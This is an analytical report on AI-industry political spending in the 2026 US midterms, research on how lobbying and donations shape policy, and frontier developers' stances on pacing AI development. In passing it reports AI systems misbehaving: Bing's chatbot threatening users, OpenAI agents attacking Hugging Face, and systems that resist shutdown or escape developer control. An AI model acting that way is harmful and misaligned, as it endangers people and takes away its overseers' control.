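The two networks had put at least $44 million into 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June, according to a CNBC analysis republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). They spent much more slowly after that. Sledge found that $50.7 million of their spending went to primaries and only 5% of the total went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future still had about $34 million in cash.

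Campaign finance experts who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had discovered how unpopular AI was. But a network that wants support from both parties also has reason to avoid races that might decide control of the House, because helping one party's candidate would antagonize the other party. The network also said it had always considered primaries a better use of money. These reasons could explain why it spent little in November, but not why it had raised so much more than it spent.

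The donors' behaviour is stronger evidence of a backlash. Greg Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out in September after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In mid-October Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named funders, said through a spokesman that he would not donate again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

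Brockman's withdrawal is some evidence against the claim that AI creates its own defenders. Many employees of frontier developers own shares and would lose money in a slowdown, so they should be among those defenders. Some at OpenAI instead used their influence to reduce the industry's political spending, stopping three times the amount the network had spent against Bores. OpenAI depends on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so those researchers may have more influence over their executives than most workers do.

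The retreat was also only partial. In the last weeks, Leading the Future raised its spending on Graham until her race accounted for 14% of its super PACs' total spending on federal candidates. Sledge's 5% figure covers both networks and a period that ended before most of that money appeared.

### Which total is right?

Published totals for Leading the Future range from $27 million to $54 million, mainly because they cover different periods and different kinds of spending.

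| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $26 million to $27.4 million | Independent expenditures in federal primaries | Primary season |
| about $34 million | Independent expenditures in federal primaries ($26 million) and the general election ($8 million) | To 20 October |
| $37.3 million | All federal independent expenditures | To late November |
| at least $54 million | Everything the network spent on the midterms, by the widest count | Whole campaign |
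| $34 million | Cash that it had not spent | October |

The first three figures are consistent. If the primaries cost $27.4 million and the whole campaign cost $37.3 million, the general election cost about $10 million, more than half of which was for Graham. One $34 million figure is money spent and the other is money left over, so the match is a coincidence.

The $54 million is harder to account for because NDTV Profit doesn't break it down. The $37.3 million covers only independent expenditures in federal races, so it leaves out the more than $2 million the network spent on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. The network would also have had staff and consultants to pay, and advertising by Build American AI may make up much of the rest. The $37.3 million is the best figure for comparing candidate advertising, but $54 million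 is probably closer to the network's total spending.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but CNBC found that all the groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent only $39 million on federal candidates by 20 October. The nonprofit's policy advertising, together with grants such as the $3 million the network gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, could explain much of the difference. Subtracting Leading the Future's share from Sledge's primary total leaves $23 million to $25 million for Public First, so the two sides spent nearly the same amount on candidates in the primaries.

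In the spring, Transformer suggested that Public First might turn out to be "a paper tiger", but it was wrong about the money. The near-equality in funding is evidence against the prediction that the industry's lead over its opponents would widen. That evidence is limited because Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, pays for half of the main opposition nonprofit. Without Anthropic and its employees, the opposition might have had little money.

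Both networks were small compared with some other spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, and Elon Musk, who owns several companies, including an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the election as a whole.

### What the winners said about AI

Two of the new members of Congress whom Public First supported, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, have an unusual record of writing AI laws. Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI Act. Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised after the election to work for federal transparency and technical standards. All three already held such views, so the network helped elect them and didn't have to persuade them.

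Leading the Future's winners are less predictable on AI policy. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after the network spent its $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000, stayed closer to the network's position and stressed American competitiveness. The network also supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary, weeks before he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models.

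Some of these politicians may still be useful to the network when Congress settles the details, because someone who supports federal guardrails may want weak ones, or may want federal law to replace the states' rules. But the donors' spending clearly hasn't produced a group of legislators who reject AI regulation.

Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, noted after the election that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes, so 41 senators are enough to block it. A few dependable allies in the Senate could be more useful to the network than dozens in the House, but the Senate candidate on whom it spent the most lost.

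## How much does political money change policy?

According to *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), a summary from the American Journal of Political Science, much of the public thinks donations obviously sway politicians, while most political scientists think they obviously don't. The disagreement has lasted because companies choose where to spend, which makes simple comparisons misleading.

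Comparing the bills a company fought with the bills it ignored can make lobbying against a bill appear to help it pass. Suppose a company lobbies against five bills that each have a 60% chance of passing, and ignores five others that each have a 20% chance. If its lobbying cuts the chances of the first five by 20 points, each will still have a 40% chance, twice that of the bills it ignored. Other comparisons can overstate the influence of money, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them and would have voted the same way without the donation.

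### Donations and votes

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why people spent so little on American politics when government decisions were worth so much. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) revisited his question using data from the 2000 elections. Defence firms and their staff gave $13.2 million in that election year, when the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. Another economist estimated that $192,000 of donations from sugar producers in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years.

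Companies donated less than they would have if such returns were really available. Forty percent of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers can give limited sums to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates were near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor. They also analyzed the share of important votes on which each House member sided with the US Chamber of Commerce from 1978 to 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed that share by at most two percentage points, whereas replacing the member with one from the other party changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the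 same member in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concluded that most donors give for the same reasons that people give to charity. The average individual donor in 2000 gave about $115, which is hardly enough to buy a favour. This supports the idea that founders' ideology explains some of the AI industry's spending, but small donors are a limited comparison, because four people supplied about 93% of the money that Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising.

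The study's age is its main weakness as a guide to AI political spending. PACs spent only about $20 million on independent expenditures in the 2000 elections, and super PACs didn't exist. Leading the Future alone spent $37.3 million in 2026. The study also compares each politician with himself in other years, so it can't detect the effect of replacing him with somebody else, which is what a super PAC often tries to do.

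### Who gets a meeting

Political money may bring influence that doesn't show up in votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors can get meetings more easily. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, the group recruited about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns, then asked the local representative's office to meet them. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to make themselves available to those groups than to the other groups.

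The offices told about the donations were chosen at random, so shared ideology can't explain the difference. These were ordinary donors, without famous names or gifts to super PACs, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of the experiment, so large donors presumably do even better.

The experiment covered one group, one bill and the representatives of one party. Offices may also have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the issue. More importantly, nobody tested whether the meetings changed what the representatives did. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* gives the usual reason to think they might, which is that access lets a group influence how a bill is drafted and then amended in committee, before most legislators vote on it.

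Kalla and Broockman also explain why so many studies of votes may have missed a real effect. If donors give mostly to politicians who are likely to oppose them, and win some over, those politicians may end up voting much like the ones who received nothing. A donor who gives to a few politicians may also get a hearing from others who hope to receive money later. In both cases, comparing politicians who received money with those who didn't will understate the money's effect.

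### Which side wins

For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors interviewed lobbyists to draw up a random sample of 98 issues, then followed each issue for four years. On most of them, policy didn't change. The side with more money did only slightly better than its opponents, partly because rich groups often opposed each other. The side defending existing policy had a much clearer advantage.

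This doesn't show that money is unimportant, because existing policy may reflect earlier victories by the same rich groups. The sample also leaves out issues that nobody was lobbying on, including any that politicians had already given up as hopeless.

### What a percentage point costs

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated how much lobbying spending changes a policy's chances of becoming law, using 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. Kang tracked individual policies because their fate can differ from that of the bill they first appear in. For instance, one energy bill failed, but Congress put its solar tax credit into the law that bailed out the banks.

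Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying unopposed would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. The average return on lobbying was still 137% to 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to each interested group, so even a small change in its chance of passing was worth more than the lobbying cost.

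These returns depend heavily on Kang's model. Companies report one total for all their lobbying, so Kang estimated how much went to each policy by assuming that companies spend until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of benefit. If energy companies are bad at judging this, the estimates are wrong. The model also leaves out environmental groups as major players.

Cutting the chance of a three-month sales ban by one percentage point might be worth $60 million to an AI company with annualized revenue of $60 billion and a 40% margin. At Kang's lowest price per point, the company would get back 24 times what it spent, which raises Tullock's puzzle again. Either a point costs far more when the whole industry's future is at stake, or AI companies are spending much less than would be profitable.

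The Waxman-Markey climate bill suggests that points do cost more in a big lobbying fight. The bill would have cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, using permits that companies could trade. It passed the House in 2009 but not the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all lobbying spending at the time, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

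To work out which companies wanted the bill to pass without relying on their claims, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode compared share prices with the odds in a betting market on whether it would become law. If a company's share price tended to fall when the bill's odds rose, investors expected the company to lose from it. Meng and Rode then fitted a model of competitive lobbying to these estimated gains and losses and to the companies' lobbying spending. They calculated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without lobbying, and that lobbying cut this to 42%.

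The likely winners had spent more than the likely losers, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from Rode's research institute. So the losers' lobbying must have been more effective per dollar. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that Meng and Rode couldn't say why, but suggested that the losers may have been better organised, better informed, or more able to lobby on related issues at the same time.

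If the losers spent less than half of the $700 million and produced a net fall of 13 points, each point cost them at most about $27 million. That ceiling is about ten times Kang's lowest price, though the two models aren't directly comparable. emLab, Meng's research group, reports that each extra dollar had less effect than the one before.

The 13 points are an estimate from a model of a single bill. They don't establish that lobbying made the bill fail, since a bill with a 55% chance of passing fails almost half the time. Meng names several other causes, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which left the Democrats without enough votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

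Investors seem to think lobbying is worth something. When Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, shares in firms that lobbied fell by 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, after adjusting for market movements, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. But these declines reflect everything firms lobby for, including contracts and tax breaks, so they are weak evidence about firms' power to stop a regulation.

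### Bills that nobody introduces

All of this research has trouble detecting threats that work. If a legislator doesn't introduce a bill because a rich industry would attack her, there is no vote or amendment to study, and perhaps no lobbying on the bill. Kang (2015) acknowledges in a blog post that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda. Kalla and Broockman compare the problem to judging the role of guns in robberies by looking only at robberies where someone fires one.

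Deterrence could still leave traces, though each has an innocent explanation.

| What to compare | What deterrence would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators whom a super PAC might attack, and similar ones who are retiring | After a well-known attack, only the exposed legislators sponsor fewer or weaker AI bills | Voters in the exposed districts have changed their minds |
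| A sponsor's early drafts and the bill as introduced | Strict provisions disappear before any company objects to them | The sponsor found a flaw or copied another state's law |
| Political spending and new laws over several years | Spending falls but strict laws remain rare | Few people want strict laws |

The first comparison is the most useful. Suppose 100 exposed legislators sponsored ten strict AI bills in the year before an attack and six in the year after, while 100 similar legislators about to retire went from ten to nine. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the attack deterred about three bills. Interviews with legislators and their staff could help confirm this, although few politicians would want to admit that an attack had deterred them.

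Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores may have served as a warning of this kind. It didn't deter everyone. A month after he lost, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed a power to suspend dangerous models, and California's legislature later passed two bills on independent assessments and auditors. But neither California bill would bring back a release rule like the one in SB 1047, and the public record can't show whether anyone considered proposing one and decided against it.

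### Influence through expertise

AI companies can also influence policy by supplying the knowledge that officials rely on. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. They show which channels of influence these experts were worried about, but not how much companies influenced policy through any of them.

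Industry has deep ties to AI research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also cites a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had worked for big technology companies or received funding from them.

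These ties matter most when people say governments need more evidence before regulating. Seventeen researchers published an article in 2024 asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted AI policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of them, including Fei-Fei Li, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Li was a critic of SB 1047 and later helped lead Newsom's working group. A note added to the article in October 2024 said several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Newsom's veto message and Zoe Lofgren's letter against SB 1047 made similar appeals to evidence.

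A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence before imposing an expensive rule. But companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. The demand for evidence can also lead to regulation, as it did in California, where SB 53 requires reports that will provide some of that evidence.

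*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. One might expect businesses to cite more research than other groups if the industry's main advantage were technical knowledge.

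Tran and colleagues conclude that the industry probably can't capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. They also think the pattern conflicts with companies' calls for evidence-based policy. But counting citations is a crude measure of influence. A company whose staff can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources in its comments, and it can leave the legal arguments to its trade association. Some of the businesses in the study weren't AI companies. Most importantly, the researchers couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals hadn't yet led to one.

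Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have more influence than other commenters over final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often mention a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

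Some people draw the opposite lesson from Stigler's theory of capture, that legislators should do less. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies will end up shaping any law written specially for new technology, so legislators should mostly leave AI to older, general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts. Stigler's theory fits the large developers' support for audits better than the trade associations' opposition to them. Relying on general law would also suit companies that want no limits on development, because a negligence claim usually comes after somebody has been hurt.

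### What this means for limits on AI

The research suggests that the industry will find it easier to block a slowdown than to pass a law of its own. Suppose a bill must pass five stages, such as committees, floor votes and a signature, with an 80% chance at each. Its overall chance is about 33%. Supporters can raise that to 41% by guaranteeing passage at one stage, while opponents can reduce it to zero by blocking the bill at one stage.

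Existing policy also favours the industry in an unusual way. If Congress does nothing about AI, companies go on training more capable models, whereas inaction on farm subsidies leaves farming much as before. But the government can sometimes act without a new law, as it did in June 2026 when it halted the launch of an Anthropic model. The industry's advantage is then smaller, because the company has to get a decision changed.

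In Meng and Rode's model, giving free permits to the companies that stood to lose most weakened their opposition and made the climate bill more likely to pass. A pause like Barnett's, which would leave existing models in use, might similarly soften developers' opposition.

The studies also suggest looking for the industry's influence in the text of bills more than in the votes. SB 53 passed easily, so a study of votes would count it as a heavy defeat for the trade associations that opposed it and miss the amendments that had weakened the bill a week earlier. However, the companies may not need donations to get access to the legislators drafting a bill. A legislator writing a bill on frontier models would want to hear from OpenAI and Anthropic even if neither had ever made a political donation.

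The idea that money loses its power once the public is watching has less support. Culpepper's work on takeovers and executive pay points that way, but none of these studies of lobbying and donations tests it, and Waxman-Markey seems to count against it. The bill attracted more lobbying than any other policy between 2000 and 2016, and journalists wrote about the lobbying at the time, yet opponents still seem to have cut its chances substantially. Publicity may make influence more expensive but not impossible. At $27 million a point, what OpenAI and Anthropic are on course to spend on federal lobbying in 2026 would buy about half a point. But a company that stood to lose $9 billion from a bill could pay that price many times over and still come out ahead.

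## Does the industry oppose slowing AI down, or only certain rules?

A company would spend that much only to stop something it opposed, but in 2026 several frontier developers said they wanted AI to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Public statements are easy to make, so a better guide to each company's position is how it has treated measures that would hold back its own models.

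### How long would each measure delay a model?

| Measure | Delay to more capable models | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban on advanced development | Until Congress creates a regulator, or for good | – | Anthropic |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next one | Up to 60 to 90 days per model | Anthropic | – |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Weeks, or until the danger passes | Anthropic, in a limited form | OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, in the case of SB 1047 |
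| Audits and incident reports | Little or none | Anthropic, OpenAI | TechNet, CCIA |
| Liability for harm | None directly, but fear of lawsuits may make a company wait | Anthropic | Meta and CalChamber, in the case of SB 1047 |
| Limits on chip exports | Delays Chinese developers, not American ones | Anthropic | Nvidia |
| Rules on use, such as hiring or lending | None | – | xAI |

Cost and legal risk explain some of this opposition better than delay does. xAI sued over Colorado's rules on hiring and lending, which would not have delayed any model, and TechNet opposed yearly audits in Illinois that don't depend on what a company releases. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how the same groups would respond to a slowdown.

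The strictest proposal in the table is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Companies already use their models to speed up research, so the ban might apply fairly soon, depending on how officials read the definition.

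Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He had been more open to a pause in September, when his plan for talks with China included one as the last of four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. It is unclear whether he objects to every pause or only to one that China doesn't join. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to clarify this and presumes that he would oppose a pause either way.

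Anthropic has been much more willing to let the government block individual models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. He proposed that independent testers check the largest ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to give up much of its power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei says nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so a law might have missed the worst of them. His explanation is more believable because Anthropic made the same argument at the time.

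He also wants to keep companies liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Bills in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and separately from Representative Lori Trahan, would go further on hacking by letting people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over it.

### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger Willison later gave the total as 1,324 and named Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and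 OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signers. The day after the letter was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter asks for less than its title suggests, and an executive could sign it without committing the company to anything. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks governments to prepare for later coordination, not to change the pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

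Axios' comparison with a prisoner's dilemma helps explain why the companies wanted government involved. In an example with invented numbers, two rival companies each gain 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer a rule that slowed them down together. Each would therefore refuse to slow down alone and still have good reason to lobby for a binding rule. A company that expected to win might value the race at 9 instead of 5 and would oppose the rule.

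Amodei's September plan follows this logic. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and it urged its rivals to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with China. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's endorsement was more limited. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities.

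OpenAI has also asked for some binding rules. Three days before Amodei's essay, it called for mandatory national safety regulation, according to Reuters, and it had already supported the Illinois audit law. Its federal lobbying on antitrust protection might also help companies agree to slow down. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as rivals conspiring to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. But in its filing, OpenAI mentions protection for sharing information, which could mean warning rivals about a security flaw. That protection wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow down.

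The main resistance to Amodei's call came from governments. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Chinese officials were also hostile, and the state-run Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This resistance is hard to blame on lobbying by the leading developers, because their chief executives had asked for the opposite. Some of the industry's investors may have encouraged Trump's view, but he also had his own reason to resist, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

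### Who would rather not slow down

Andreessen Horowitz is the clearest opponent of slowing AI down. The firm fought SB 1047 and then criticised the much milder SB 53, and its founders supplied most of the money for Leading the Future. An investor that objects even to publishing a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, would probably object to a pause. Meta also fought SB 1047, but this is weaker evidence that it opposes slowing down, because its main complaint was about open-weight models.

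In February 2026, even Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause its own development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way. But the pledge was also the commitment most likely to hurt Anthropic, and the company dropped it before any law had replaced it.

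UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic slowed down somewhat in November by postponing pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, until January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if security was still inadequate in January. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up some of the lost time. OpenAI had also paused some of its training, but that was a response to its agents attacking Hugging Face in July.

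Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). If a company trained a frontier model every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the cycle and 90 days about half. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic could also sell the new model during the wait, so the promise costs it little revenue. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer wait Amodei wants is too short.

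The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, required less of its signers. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to press reports. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But since Nvidia and Meta could sign without giving up anything, their signatures are poor evidence that they would accept a binding rule. A voluntary accord could make a law less likely if companies cited it as proof that no law was needed. Amodei doesn't argue that Congress needn't act, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

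### Nvidia and the limits on chips

Chip exports divide the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent. None of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

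Huang was trying to sell chips, not to prevent an American slowdown, but his success could make one harder to achieve. The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up, and Chinese developers with more chips would catch up sooner. Amodei accepts this reasoning and supports tighter chip controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. He backs three bills on chips, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Anthropic loses nothing by taking this position, since it sells no chips and competes with Chinese models.

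The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls would work this way. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the trailing country keeps racing until it comes to fear a catastrophe more. Cutting its chip supply doesn't change that. If this is right, Amodei's controls might keep America ahead without bringing China closer to an agreement.

Huang resigned on 12 November during a scandal with suspected links to Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors. The scandal and Huang's return added momentum to a bipartisan push to put chip limits in the annual defence bill, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported. Huang's close relationship with the president had helped him win the H200 decision, which became much harder to defend once the public was watching, as Culpepper would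 expect. Nvidia has since looked for lobbyists with ties to the Democrats, who will control Congress from January.

### The bill Anthropic wrote

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and was circulating it privately among legislators when Politico obtained a copy in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that companies could pay their evaluators directly, provided the pay didn't depend on the results.

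Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt the model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

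Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. California's SB 53 already uses the same thresholds, but it uses them to define the risks that developers must report on and manage, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government may act.

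More importantly, the draft omits automated AI research from its three grounds for blocking a model, although Amodei's June essay listed it as one of four dangers. Six weeks after the draft leaked, he called for a legal speed limit on that kind of research. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represented the framework the company had published in June, which is hard to reconcile with the omission.

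The requirement for a judge is easier to defend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the government banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could therefore sincerely want the government to have power over dangerous models and still fear that officials would misuse it. However, the requirement would probably have made the June suspension harder to impose, so it also served Anthropic's commercial interest.

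Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two bills overlap heavily, but the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model without asking a judge. By the end of November Bullock was much harsher, writing that Anthropic had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", and that this bill did none of the sensible things in Amodei's latest essay.

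His count leaves out the chip bills, which restrict Chinese developers, but he seems to be right about the federal bills that would bind Anthropic itself. His prediction that Anthropic will continue to oppose strong state laws is less convincing, because the company supported SB 53 and the Illinois audit law, and Amodei says it also helped pass New York's RAISE Act. However, none of these three laws has a release rule, so Anthropic's support doesn't show whether it would accept a law that delayed its models.

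### Why does Anthropic pay for pro-regulation politics?

Anthropic has given about $40 million to a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, and it opposed the ten-year ban on state laws that much of the industry wanted. Its leaders may simply believe what they say. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and in 2023, when the company had hardly any revenue, he asked the Senate for mandatory testing and audits. His views have also isolated Anthropic within the industry. It was the only frontier developer that declined to sign a letter led by Huang opposing restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

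Conviction can also explain why Anthropic opposes a pause. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that safe practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better when the careful company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top. The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost anything Anthropic does, since under Amodei's theory commercial success also promotes safety.

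David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, sees regulatory capture instead. The charge, as described in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), is that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this charge against the September plan, arguing that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". It also claims that the evaluators Amodei favours have personal and financial ties to Anthropic. The charge has a basis in economic theory. An agreement among the leading companies to develop new models more slowly would restrict output, and Stigler would expect established firms to ask the state for barriers that keep newcomers out.

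Nearly every start-up would be exempt from the June framework, so the usual charge that Anthropic is burdening start-ups fits it badly. Baker Botts notes that the framework covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The charge is stronger for open-weight models, which are cheaper for customers and compete directly with Anthropic's. Amodei says they are harder to keep safe because nobody can recall them, and Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban". OpenAI also sells closed models, yet it signed Huang's letter, which Anthropic refused to sign. This suggests that protecting sales of closed models is not the whole explanation.

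A speed limit on AI development could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on who has to obey it. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If that rule became law, it would hold back whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. If every large developer had to wait equally long after each new model, the rule would tend to preserve the current ranking, which suits Anthropic and OpenAI.

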